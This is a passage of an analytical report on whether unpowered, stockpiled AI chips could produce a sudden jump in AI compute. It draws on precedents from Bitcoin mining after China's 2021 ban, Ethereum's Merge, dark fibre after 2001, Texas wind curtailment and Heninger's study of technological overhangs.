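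In the example, each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second for the data centers to exchange their changes to the model. Signals take 24 milliseconds of that quarter second to travel the length of the network, and sending the changes to the model's 72 trillion parameters takes most of the rest. This requires connections of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even if processing had to stop during each exchange, the run would take at most five extra days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

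Distance is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it seems, if one company plans for it. Stored chips that gain power at unrelated sites would be harder to use together, because their owners may be competitors and the sites may have no suitable cables between them. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary business internet connection could send the changes in under a second only for a model with up to 560 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Laying dedicated cables across state lines would also require permits.

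Adding sites doesn't speed up a training run indefinitely, either. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch further adds little to what the model learns from each step. Each additional network link can also fail. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, and to spread training across regions only when they can't.

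Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says that Microsoft, Google and others are building interconnected data centers at gigawatt scale. If one of these companies had stored chips at several linked sites, it could use them in a single large training run soon after power arrived. Chips belonging to many smaller owners would mostly go to inference and experiments.

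### Can smooth growth in compute produce sudden abilities?

Average performance can improve gradually while performance on a particular task changes quickly. Ho and colleagues use an S-shaped curve to relate a model's overall capability to its score on each benchmark. Scores stay near zero while the benchmark is too hard, rise steeply as capability approaches the benchmark's difficulty, and flatten near 100%.

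Doubling training compute adds about 0.085 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, based on their conversion between capability and time horizon. On a benchmark where the leading models normally improve from 10% to 90% in a year, that would raise a model's score from 50% to 66%. With *u* at 25%, the score would rise to 57%. On a benchmark where models score close to zero, the same release would barely change the score.

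Tasks with many steps can magnify small improvements in reliability. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. Cutting the mistake rate by a tenth, to 0.9%, raises that to 40%. On a 500-step job, the success rate rises by about two thirds, but only from 0.7% to 1.1%, which is still too low to be useful. Adoption could change more sharply when a model passes the level of reliability that customers require. A company that won't automate a job until AI succeeds 90% of the time might not use a model that succeeds 89% of the time, but use one heavily at 91%.

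Some abilities may also emerge in ways that benchmarks don't predict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that bigger and better training runs produce qualitatively new capabilities, often in subtle and surprising ways. Developers also train for particular skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse than expected on an image-based one. A lab that used all its new chips to train one skill could therefore improve it by more than the averages suggest.

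The evidence for smooth progress is that the capability of the best models in Ho and colleagues' data rises in a roughly straight line over time, even though their method uses no information about dates or compute. Developers added a lot of hardware during part of that period. For example, Colossus 1 grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. But expansions like this were part of the normal growth of compute, so they are only weak evidence about what a much faster expansion would do.

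Even if an important ability appears suddenly at some level of training compute, a release would bring it forward by only 3.6 months for developers that scale up in step with the world, assuming *u* is 25% and compute grows 2.6-fold a year. A company that held most of the stored chips could gain more time, and could reach several such levels with one new model instead of two or three successive ones.

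## Idle mining machines after China's 2021 ban and Ethereum's 2022 change

Cryptocurrency mining offers the closest precedents for a large stock of idle AI chips. After China banned mining in 2021, about half of the computing power used to mine Bitcoin lost its electricity within weeks. Millions of graphics cards lost their main use overnight when Ethereum stopped relying on mining in 2022.

Miners run machines that guess numbers to solve a puzzle. Whoever first finds a solution adds the next block of transactions to the currency's shared record and earns new coins. The hash rate is the total number of guesses that all the machines make each second. Anyone can estimate it, because the difficulty of the puzzle and the time of every block are public. No such measure exists of how many AI chips are running.

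### The ban and the recovery

On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council promised to crack down on Bitcoin mining. The four main mining provinces issued their own orders between May 25 and June 18 (George, Han and Salvo, 2026, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*). Some miners had almost no warning. Forkast reported that the Chinese company BIT Mining learned on June 19 that its data center in Sichuan would lose power at 9 p.m. that day.

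China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*). The share just before the ban may have been slightly higher, since *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) estimates it at 51%, based on how far the worldwide hash rate fell.

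Bitcoin's seven-day average hash rate fell from a record 180 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 180 billion billion guesses per second, to around 90 EH/s in early July. It recovered to 135 EH/s by September 9, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's hash rate has recovered by 50% since June crash* (2021). Luxor (2022), a mining services company, recorded a new high in December. The full recovery took about five months from the low point, or seven from the first announcement.

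Single-day figures look more dramatic. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 EH/s on June 27. But miners find blocks at random, so an unlucky day can look like a fall in computing power.

### Where the machines went

Fourteen large mining companies moved more than two million machines out of China in the months after the ban, according to a Financial Times count cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. A few were running again almost immediately. BIT Mining expected its first 320 machines to be working in Kazakhstan by June 27, eight days after the Sichuan site lost power.

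Most of its fleet took much longer. The company had more than 50,000 machines in China in April, but by September it had moved fewer than 10,000 of them to Kazakhstan. Chinese miners had quickly taken the spare space in Russia and Central Asia. Compute North, an American company that houses other people's machines, told The Block that it had no room for its new Chinese customers' machines until 2022. A machine switched off in June and sent there would have been idle for at least six months.

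Kazakhstan took in machines faster than its grid could power them. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, interviewed a sales manager who was getting dozens of calls a day from China. His company had just opened a 180 MW site, the country's most powerful. Kazakhstan's electricity use grew by 8% in 2021, up from the usual 1 or 2%, and on January 25, 2022, the south of the country lost power for about twelve hours. The government then told most miners to stop, and police closed sites that refused. Some of the owners affected had probably moved their machines there because of China's ban.

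The United States gained the most. Its share of the hash rate rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August, according to Rauchs. Some of that increase came from new machines, and some from the drop in the total hash rate.

### Moved machines, new machines and hidden ones

Restarted machines and new ones cannot be told apart in the worldwide hash rate. North American miners had ordered large numbers of machines in 2020, and these were arriving just as the Chinese machines were shut down. The Block calculated from public announcements that the big North American companies would receive at least 25,000 machines a month. If each made 100 trillion guesses a second (100 TH/s), six months of deliveries would add 15 EH/s.

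Many miners in China also carried on, or soon started again. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by their internet addresses, put China's hash rate at zero in July and August, then at 30 EH/s in September, or 22% of the world total. Miners could not have found hidden sites for that many machines in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many had kept working behind foreign internet addresses and later stopped hiding their location. Still, the worldwide hash rate had fallen by about as much as China's share, so most Chinese machines must have been off at the low point.

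By January 2022 the worldwide hash rate averaged about 188 EH/s, 98 EH/s above its low point. The table gives a rough breakdown of the increase. The first row is a maximum because the breakdown assumes that all the machines running in China in January had been off in early July 2021.

| Source of the increase, July 2021 to January 2022 | EH/s |
|---|---|
| Machines running in China again | up to 40 |
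| New machines from announced North American orders | 15 |
| Machines moved abroad, and all other new machines | 43 or more |

The machines that moved were mostly older and slower. The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* reports that one BIT Mining shipment to Kazakhstan contained 4,033 machines with a total of 0.121 EH/s, or 30 TH/s each. If this was typical, all two million exported machines would have provided 60 EH/s, but many were still waiting for a site.

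Moved machines therefore probably account for less than half of the recovery. Trade data support this. George and colleagues found that American imports of mining machines grew 58% more than imports of similar electronics after the ban, and they attribute this mainly to higher American demand rather than to Chinese owners selling off idle machines. Bitcoin's price also more than doubled between July and November. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) finds that cryptocurrency and hardware prices were the main drivers of the worldwide boom in machine imports at the time, so many of the new machines would have arrived without a ban.

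### Did the hash rate overshoot?

The hash rate rose by 50% between early July and early September, growing about five times as fast as it had before the ban. Earlier in the year it had taken about four months to grow by 20%, from an average of 149 EH/s in January to the spring record of 180 EH/s.

But this burst of growth did not lift the hash rate above its earlier trend. If it had kept growing from its spring record at only half the earlier pace, it would have reached about 218 EH/s by January 2022. The actual average was 188 EH/s. It reached 248 EH/s on one day in February, but a single day's figure is weak evidence because it depends partly on luck.

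Miners also had less reason to overshoot than AI companies would. Bitcoin pays out a nearly fixed number of coins a day, however many machines compete. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that a ban in one place therefore raises the earnings of miners elsewhere, which draws machines back until the extra profit is gone. AI companies don't compete for a fixed payout. Rents fall when the supply of computing rises, but lower prices can also attract new customers.

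### Machines that waited too long

In November 2021 mining companies had more machines than they could power, much as Amazon and Microsoft later would with AI chips. Bitcoin had just reached a record $69,000, which would normally have pushed the price of mining machines to a record too. Instead they cost 15 to 20% less than in the spring, because so many buyers had nowhere to plug them in, according to The Block's *Spot bitcoin mining hardware prices are lagging behind BTC's rally* (2021). Many companies had machines in warehouses. Some buyers had no power at all and had to either resell their machines or hold them until they found power.

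Holding idle machines turned out badly. In December 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that the mining company CleanSpark had bought 3,843 machines for about $1,500 each, down from $13,000 a year earlier. Another company, Argo, said it would have to shut down unless it could sell machines it had never unpacked. Most of this damage came from the crash in Bitcoin's price, along with higher electricity costs. But a machine that had been running since 2021 would have earned some money before its price fell.

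Estimates of the number of mining machines in storage by September 2022 varied. Luxor put it at 276,000 worldwide, while a CleanSpark executive guessed 250,000 to 500,000 in the United States alone, according to ChainCatcher's *Data*. At 100 TH/s each, 276,000 machines would add 28 EH/s and 500,000 would add 50 EH/s. If the machines then running produced about 248 EH/s, the February high, between 10% and 17% of total capacity was in storage. Bitcoin's public hash rate covers only running machines, so it could not be used to count those in storage.

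Mining machines lose value quickly even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a machine earns $10 a day and uses $3 of electricity, for a profit of $7. If the worldwide hash rate doubles and the price of Bitcoin stays the same, the machine earns $5 and the profit falls to $2. If the hash rate doubles again, the machine earns $2.50, and its owner should switch it off. A stored machine's potential profit falls in the same way, but its owner misses the $7 a day it could have earned at the start.

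*Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025), a blog post by an early Nvidia engineer, cites an estimate that mining machines cover their electricity costs for only about 16 months, although mining companies spread the cost of the machines over five years. Some last longer where power is cheap. The Antminer S9 produced as much as 78% of Bitcoin's hash rate in 2018 and still about 23% in 2020, according to The Block's *Antminer S9s produce around 23% of bitcoin's current hash rate*.

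The ban briefly helped old machines that still had power, because halving the hash rate doubled the number of coins each one earned. It helped old machines that had lost power much less, because a slow machine takes up as much rack space as a fast one and costs about as much to ship. Some Chinese miners sold their machines instead of moving them, and the least efficient ones were probably the hardest to sell.

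AI chips have so far aged more slowly than mining machines, and H100 rents rose for much of 2026. DSHR expects AI chips to fall out of use as mining machines did, once their work no longer pays for their power.

### Ethereum's idle graphics cards

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, in a software change called the Merge. It now chooses who adds each block by lottery among people who have deposited coins. Its miners had mostly used graphics cards (GPUs), the same basic kind of chip used to train AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022), the network's computing power equaled that of 9.5 million Nvidia RTX 3080 cards. Since many miners had older or slower cards, the actual number was probably closer to 20 million. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?*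 (2022) reported estimates of the cards' value ranging from about $8 billion to $20 billion.

Unlike the Chinese ban, the Merge was expected. Ethereum's developers had planned it for years, and many miners sold their cards early. Second-hand prices fell a long way before the cards became idle. Harper's *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* reports that three popular Nvidia cards lost about 60% of their price between August 2021 and August 2022, and forecasts a further fall of about 25% by the end of 2022. The Merge was only one cause. Cryptocurrency prices had also slumped, and card prices had started unusually high because of the pandemic chip shortage.

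On the day of Ethereum's change, miners could switch to another currency by running different software, since their cards were already plugged in. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, measured how much of Ethereum's computing power went to other coins, adjusting for differences between their puzzles. De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, looked at only two of these coins, so his figures are lower at first.

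| Time after the Merge | Share of Ethereum's former hash rate on other coins | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | at least 41% | Kiffer and colleagues |
| First days | 25% (two coins) | De Vries |
| One month | 20% (two coins) | De Vries |
| Five and a half months | at least 12% | Kiffer and colleagues |

Most miners gave up on the other coins because mining them paid so little. Ethereum's miners had earned about $22.1 million a day, while Ethereum Classic, the largest alternative, paid about $0.5 million a day. Tom's Hardware tested an RTX 3090 that would have earned $2.80 a day before the Merge. Afterwards it earned $0.65 a day and used $0.80 of electricity.

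Days before the Merge, Luxor's chief operating officer told The Block that other coins could support about 100 TH/s of Ethereum's computing power. This was close to the 116 TH/s that Kiffer and colleagues found still mining those coins the following March. An estimate based on the first day after the Merge would have overstated the cards' lasting use by a factor of more than three.

### Why few of the cards went into AI

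Two large mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, announced that they would use their GPUs for AI and scientific computing while both were reporting heavy losses. HIVE had 6.5 TH/s of Ethereum capacity, less than 1% of the network, so even converting all of it would barely have reduced the number of idle cards.

Memory access was the main bottleneck in Ethereum mining, as *Close to the metal* explains, so a good mining card needed fast memory but not much of it. The standard RTX 3080 has 10 GB. A language model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so storing it would take 14 of these cards, and training it would take several times more. The cards would have to exchange data constantly, but mining rigs have only slow connections between cards because each card can make its guesses alone.

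The cards were also widely scattered, because most of Ethereum's miners were individuals or small businesses, often working from home. Building a training cluster would have meant buying cards from thousands of people, testing them, and putting them into new servers with a fast network, so it made more sense to buy chips designed for AI.

Demand for AI chips rose sharply within months of the Merge, while former mining cards were still plentiful. Some of the cards were useful for games, graphics or small AI models, but the idle cards did little to relieve the shortage of AI chips.

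The Merge also freed electricity. De Vries cites estimates that Ethereum had been using between 2.4 and 8.9 GW, and reports that Bitcoin miners took over some of the vacated data-center space. This may be the closest parallel to a release of stored AI chips, since Bitcoin miners had hundreds of thousands of new machines that they had no place to run yet. The release was slow, however, because little rack space was available immediately and industrial machines could not use the power freed in people's homes.

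### How far AI chips would behave like mining machines

Mining machines should be easier to put back to work than AI chips. They can run in a shipping container with fans and an ordinary internet connection, and they earn money from the first hour without a customer. George and colleagues note that AI data centers invest more in cooling and fiber-optic links, which makes them harder to move. Even so, Bitcoin's hash rate took five months to recover, with help from new machines and miners who ignored the ban. AI chips that lost their sites in the same way would probably take longer.

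Most stored AI chips are easier to put to use than the machines that left China, because their owners bought them for a particular building and many will start there when it gets power. A Chinese miner had to find a site in another country, often in competition with other miners who had been cut off. So five months is not a firm minimum for AI. A company with a finished building and matching racks could be much faster, as xAI was in Memphis.

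AI chips are also less likely to lose their use altogether. Bitcoin machines can do almost nothing except mine, and Ethereum provided most of the income from the graphics cards used to mine it. AI accelerators can switch between training, experiments and serving customers, so they would lose their main source of income, as RTX 3090s used for mining did in September 2022, only if demand for AI as a whole fell.

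Neither case is evidence of whether more computing power quickly leads to more capable AI. Doubling Bitcoin's hash rate makes the network harder to attack and changes who wins the coins, but the machines still do the same work.

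## Unlit fibre, stranded wind power and the record of catch-up growth

Telecoms and wind power, like mining, have left a lot of working equipment idle. In 2001 American telecom companies had laid far more optical fibre than they were using. In 2009 wind farms in Texas lost about a sixth of the electricity they could have generated, because the power lines were full. The wind farms are a closer match for AI chips that lack electricity, because they had customers but not enough transmission capacity to reach them, while the fibre was short of customers.

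### Fibre laid before the 2001 crash

An optical fibre is a strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. It is "dark", or unlit, until a company attaches a laser transmitter to one end and a receiver to the other. During the dot-com boom, many telephone companies built networks at the same time. According to *dark fibre* (2020), each planned to carry all the traffic in its region and expected data traffic to keep growing exponentially. If five companies each build enough for a whole region, four fifths of the capacity is surplus even when the traffic forecast is right.

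Companies also laid spare strands on purpose, because adding fibre to an open trench costs little compared with digging up the street again. A large share of unlit fibre was therefore less of a warning sign than a large share of idle AI chips would be, since chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center.

Channel Futures (2001) reported that 80% of American fibre was unlit. Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) quoted a Merrill Lynch figure that less than 9% of the world's fibre was in use. By the formula used for chips, lighting all the fibre would have multiplied working capacity by five in the United States and by more than eleven worldwide.

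Some analysts and manufacturers denied there was a glut. The research firm TeleChoice found that more than 63% of the fibre routes between major American cities were at or near capacity, according to *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001). An analyst at the Yankee Group told the Berkeley Daily Planet that there was not enough lit capacity to meet demand. The fibre makers Corning and OFS argued that people were confusing unlit strands with usable capacity.

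They had a point, since a dark strand carries nothing until somebody pays for the equipment at each end. But judging by prices, lit capacity was plentiful too. The research firm TeleGeography found that the price of leasing a long-distance connection had fallen by an average of 70% in two years, Light Reading reported. Cheaper equipment may explain part of the fall, but prices rarely drop so fast during a shortage.

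### How better equipment enlarged the surplus

While companies were laying fibre, engineers were finding ways to send more data through each strand. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many wavelengths of light down the same strand, each carrying its own data, and it increased a strand's capacity by as much as 100 times.

If a cable has 100 strands, each able to carry one channel, and traffic fills 20 of them, traffic has to grow fivefold to fill the cable. If new equipment then puts 16 channels on each strand, the same traffic fits on two strands and has to grow 80-fold to fill the cable. With traffic doubling every year, the time until the cable is full rises from 2.3 years to 6.3 years with no new fibre.

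This helps explain why forecasts of a quick recovery were risky. In 2001, TeleChoice modeled the routes between the 12 largest American cities and found that companies could use up the dark fibre as early as 2004. The example gives roughly the same date for a cable that is 80% dark, if traffic doubles every year and the equipment does not improve. Every improvement in the equipment delays that date.

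Something similar could happen with AI chips if demand were weak. If software let each chip serve twice as many customers, a company would need half as many chips for its existing customers, and more would sit idle. But a company limited by electricity still has a use for its stored chips after the software improves.

### Who used the fibre, and when

Before the crash, telecom companies often bought long-term rights to dark strands in each other's cables, which let them extend their networks without digging. Sales of strands between cities had almost stopped by early 2001, according to Lightwave's *Dark fiber market moves into metropolitan networking* (2002). Companies short of capital were leasing wavelengths instead, as Long and Dawson's *Lambda Boom* (2001) describes. A leased wavelength is one channel on a strand that another company has already lit. One strand can serve many such customers,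 so this change slowed the use of dark fibre even where traffic was growing.

Some fibre also stopped just short of potential customers. In Seattle, running a few hundred feet of fibre from the street to a building could cost $200,000, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002). A salesman for the network operator Level 3 said this was more than telecom companies or customers could pay. Even when weak demand caused a surplus, some of the fibre could therefore also lack the equipment needed to use it, and the companies had little money left to buy that equipment.

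Spending on telecom equipment grew by 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, then fell by 24% in 2001, which left it about 35% below its earlier trend. Corning idled its fibre plants and laid off 12,000 workers. Owners of idle capacity have little reason to order more, so using up old stock partly replaces new production rather than adding to it. AI companies with large stocks of chips might also cut their orders.

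It is hard to say when the fibre surplus ended, or whether all of it was ever used. Communications of the ACM describes miles of fibre from the 1990s boom that stayed unlit while companies laid new cables. An old cable may not run where one is needed now, such as to a data center far from the cities it connects.

The surplus produced no obvious jump in the capacity customers used. Carriers could light a strand whenever they wanted, but doing so made sense only when traffic on that route required it.

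Unlit fibre's potential capacity rises as transmission equipment improves, because a strand laid in 1999 can work with transmitters made years later. An AI chip's speed is fixed when it leaves the factory. If weak demand left AI chips idle for as long as some of this fibre, they would be nearly worthless by the time anyone needed them.

### Wind farms without enough power lines

West Texas has strong winds and few people. Between 2006 and 2009, developers built more than 7,000 MW of wind farms in Texas, mostly in the west and north, but the lines to the cities further east could not carry all their output. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *Fewer wind curtailments and negative power prices seen in Texas* (2014) that when the lines were full, the grid operator, ERCOT, told wind farms to produce less, which is known as curtailment. Wholesale prices in the west sometimes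 fell below zero because wind farms, which earned a federal tax credit whenever they were generating, were willing to pay to stay on.

Wind developers and grid companies each hesitate to build before the other does. Texas committed to the transmission lines first. In 2008 its Public Utility Commission chose five windy areas, called Competitive Renewable Energy Zones (CREZ), and approved enough new lines to carry 18,500 MW out of them. The commission spent 2009 to 2011 settling the routes, according to the Baker Institute's *Texas CREZ Lines*. Builders completed more than 80% of the project during 2013, as Doshi's *Wiring America* (2021) shows, and all the lines were live by the end of that year. The program took five years, cost about $7 billion and added some 3,600 miles of line.

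The table shows how much wind power Texas lost in the meantime. The curtailment figures come from the *2013 Wind Technologies Market Report*. Output for 2009 is from EIA's *Wind generates more than 10% of Texas electricity in 2014* (2015), and for 2012 and 2013 from Danko's *In Texas, Wind Nears 10% of Electricity* (2014). Output for the other years is estimated from the amount and percentage of power lost.

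| Year | Share of possible wind output lost to curtailment | Actual wind output (million MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1.2% | about 9 |
| 2008 | 8.4% | about 15 |
| 2009 | 17.1% | 18.8 |
| 2010 | 7.7% | about 25 |
| 2011 | 8.5% | about 28 |
| 2012 | 3.8% | 29.8 |
| 2013 | 1.2% | 32.7 |

Curtailment took four years to fall from its peak to its 2007 level. Most of the new lines opened in 2013, but about five sixths of the fall came before then. The largest drop came in 2010, when hardly any of the lines were ready.

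Smaller measures must have accounted for much of the drop in curtailment. ERCOT's *2010 constraints and needs report* (2010) describes revised market rules, and upgrades since 2009 that affected about 1,933 miles of line and cost more than $2 billion. ERCOT also began to use its existing lines more fully in mid-2013, when it replaced cautious assumptions about how much power they could carry with a tool that analyzes grid stability in real time. Curtailment dropped sharply, according to *Plummeting Curtailment, More Low-Cost Wind* (2014) by the Advanced Power Alliance, an industry advocacy group.

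Stored AI chips could follow the same course. Companies can get flexible grid connections and lower the power limit per chip before new power plants and substations open, so they might already be running many of their stored chips by then. Fewer idle chips would then be left to switch on than the size of those projects suggests.

### How much the lines added to output

If Texas had ended all curtailment overnight in 2009, wind output would have risen by 21%. Curtailment instead fell over four years, and new wind farms accounted for most of the growth in output. If Texas had still been losing 17.1% of its possible wind output in 2013, it would have generated about 27.4 million MWh that year instead of 32.7 million. Lower curtailment therefore explains a little over a third of the increase since 2009.

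The largest effect in a single year came in 2010, when the drop in curtailment alone would have raised output by 11%. Total output rose by about 32% that year, but it had grown by about 70% in 2008 and 21% in 2009 while curtailment was getting worse, so the release of curtailed power would have been hard to spot from total output.

The change in 2013, the year the big transmission lines opened, looks even less dramatic. Wind output grew by 9.7% according to Danko, or by 13% according to a different ERCOT report cited by EIA. Lower curtailment contributed less than 3 percentage points. EIA attributes most of the growth to more than 1,000 MW of wind turbines that developers had finished in December 2012.

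Doshi isolated the immediate effect of the lines by comparing wind output on days when different shares of the network were complete. He adjusted for the season, the time of day and how much power the wind farms could have produced. The finished network added about 0.22 GWh an hour around midnight and 0.10 GWh an hour in the late afternoon, with the number of wind farms held fixed. These gains were roughly 3 to 6% of average wind output in 2013, which was 3.7 GWh an hour.

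The lines had a much larger effect on what developers built later. Doshi matched counties that received CREZ lines with similar counties that did not, and found that from 2012 to 2019 the counties with lines had on average 73 MW, or 202%, more wind capacity. Some of those wind farms might otherwise have been built elsewhere in Texas, so the effect on the whole state was probably smaller.

Even this building boom did not start when the lines opened. Developers added less than 100 MW in the 17 months from January 2013 to May 2014, then more than 4,000 MW in the next 16 months, according to EIA's *Texas expected to keep breaking records for wind generation* (2015). The lull occurred because the federal tax credit had expired and Congress was late to renew it. EIA reported that trade associations estimated more than 7,000 MW was under construction in Texas at the end of 2013, so the boom was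 easy to see coming.

For AI, this suggests that a large new supply of electricity would matter less for chips already in storage than for the chips companies would order next. Those orders could follow faster than wind farms did, because an AI company with a powered building can fill it within months if chips are available. But the chips would arrive only as fast as they could be produced, not in a sudden release.

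### Curtailment came back

New wind and solar farms eventually filled the lines again. Each year between 2020 and 2025, Texas lost 4.0 to 4.9% of its possible wind output and 5.4 to 8.0% of its possible solar output, according to S&P Global's *Renewable energy curtailment offers a surplus opportunity for Texas data centers* (2026). The lost output in 2025 totaled 9.8 million MWh, more than a fifth of what the data centers on ERCOT's grid used that year.

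Stranded wind power varies too much with the seasons to run stored chips steadily. The lost electricity averaged 1.1 GW, but at the density of Meta's cluster it could have run about 1.5 million GB200s in March 2025 and only about 110,000 in August. Bitcoin miners can tolerate these swings, and the company Soluna has built sites next to Texas wind farms to use their surplus power. S&P Global expects AI companies to want a grid connection as backup, since they have spent too much on their chips to accept long periods of downtime, but many of them are still waiting for one.

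Stranded wind farms differ from stored chips in two ways. In 2009 a typical Texas wind farm was still selling most of its power, so its owner could wait for new transmission lines without going broke, while a chip in a warehouse earns nothing. A wind turbine also works for decades, and newer models do not make its electricity less valuable, whereas newer accelerators reduce the value of old ones. AI companies therefore have stronger reasons to hurry than Texas wind developers did, and they lose more if they fail.

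### Heninger's search for other overhangs

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for overhangs in many other technologies to learn what might follow a pause in AI development. He searched for cases where something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, halted steady progress, and rapid growth later returned the technology to its old trend. The catch-up also had to come from an input that had kept improving during the halt, as chips might during an AI pause.

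Heninger went through several hundred graphs from two collections. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and production volume. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of which track record performance. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

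The closest match he found was the land speed record. Cars had been getting faster along a fairly clear trend until 1939, when the Second World War stopped the attempts. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made little further progress until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of extremely rapid gains followed.

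The gains stopped just short of the old trend, and then progress paused again. Heninger also points out that few people had much at stake. The most expensive record cars have cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, and he suspects that someone would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more. AI companies have far more money and far stronger motives, so they would probably use a new input sooner after getting it.

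Two other graphs looked even more like an overhang. The performance of optical cables, measured by how much data they could carry and how far, improved slowly for a time, then jumped back to its earlier trend. Particle accelerators had several similar bursts. Heninger set both cases aside because the slow periods had technical causes. Each generation of cable depended on a new design, and the fourth required three changes at once, so it came later and brought a bigger improvement. Accelerator progress likewise sped up whenever physicists moved to a better design. No outside obstacle had held back either technology, so neither case shows much about what happens when such an obstacle is removed.

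Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, seemed a more promising case because industrial methods improved a great deal during it. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs before and after. Estimates show that Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

### Why overhangs might be rare

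Heninger offered three speculative explanations for finding so little. First, governments seldom end a ban suddenly and completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later scientists replaced it with strict guidelines. Second, a ban scares away investors and skilled workers, who may be slow to return. Third, banning a technology can slow progress in its inputs. AI is one of the largest markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so a pause in AI would give chip makers less reason to improve them.

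Most of these problems don't arise in a power shortage. Investors tend to see a shortage as a sign of strong demand, researchers keep working on the chips that are running, and chip makers keep selling as long as their customers expect to get power eventually. Only Heninger's first explanation applies well to a power shortage, because electricity also tends to arrive in stages. The explanations therefore give less reason to doubt an overhang of stored chips than to doubt one after a ban.

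Heninger's method could also have missed an overhang of the size that now seems plausible, so his search is weak evidence against modest jumps, though it is decent evidence against enormous ones. If a quarter of all AI chips lacked power, releasing them would raise running compute by a third. On a graph that covers decades and several factors of ten, an increase of a third is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The fall in curtailment in Texas released idle capacity, but it is barely visible in the state's total wind output.

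### Replies to Heninger

A commenter on his post suggested another example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted battleship building until it lapsed in 1936. Aircraft kept improving in those years, and during the Second World War the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. By the commenter's figures, the US Navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945.

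Heninger found a pattern like an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for those of the other great powers. The data also mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. A writer on naval history added that the United States would have built a huge fleet in any war with Japan, with or without the treaty. This seems right. The war made the country willing to spend more on ships, so the surge is a better guide to what a government could do with AI in an emergency than to what happens when a limit ends.

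Other commenters argued that AI responds more directly to its main input, computing power, than most technologies do to theirs. An AI lab can often run its existing software on more chips, whereas a racing driver can't use a jet engine until someone designs a car around it. One commenter noted that researchers have repeatedly broken records soon after a hardware upgrade, just by trying methods that the old hardware could not handle.

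This is a good reason to expect a fast response, but it could still be small. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute lengthens time horizons by only about 37%.

Another commenter thought an overhang was less special than it sounds. Most technologies have plenty of some inputs and are held up by a missing one, yet nobody says flying cars are in an "aluminum overhang". On this view, the useful question is which input will run short next. Once Texas had its new transmission lines, a lapsed tax credit held up new wind farms. An AI company that suddenly got enough power might still lack finished data halls, memory, paying customers or good research ideas, and whichever ran out first would limit the gain.

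Nuclear power shows how a long interruption can weaken the other inputs. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, before stricter safety rules pushed costs up. Heninger observes that even advocates of nuclear power expect looser rules to cut construction costs only about tenfold, far less than the old trend would imply if extended to the present. A commenter replied that unused reactor designs are an overhang, but agreed that growth would start slowly because the industry would first have to rebuild its workforce and factories.

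AI companies that are short of power stay in practice, so they could use extra chips quickly. They also have less catching up to do, because they have already tried many of their ideas on the chips they had, while a ban might leave a field with years of untried ideas. The end of a power shortage should therefore bring a quicker but smaller burst of progress than the end of a ban of the same length, a difference that also matters in the dispute over pausing AI.

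Patent expiries, suggested in the comments, deserve a proper study. When the patent on an important input expires, the input's price can fall quickly, and manufacturers can suddenly afford much more of it. This would resemble the arrival of electricity more closely than the end of a ban does, and there should be many cases to examine.

### Expected speed of absorption

These cases suggest that companies take years to absorb a large stock of idle equipment when it depends on infrastructure in many places. Texas took four years to eliminate most of its curtailment, with more than half of the improvement in the first year. Some fibre was still unlit long after the crash because demand never reached it. Bitcoin's recovery, the fastest of these cases, took five months and relied partly on new machines. The cases are few and none closely matches that of AI chips, but they agree fairly well with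 the one to three years that idle chips seem to need, given the limits on power supplies and construction work.

The next table shows the effect of different catch-up speeds if a quarter of delivered compute lacked power at the start and delivered compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year. In the third row, the unpowered share falls by the same proportion as wind curtailment did in Texas in 2010.

| What happens in the first year | Unpowered share after one year | Growth in running compute during the year |
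|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 25% | 2.6-fold |
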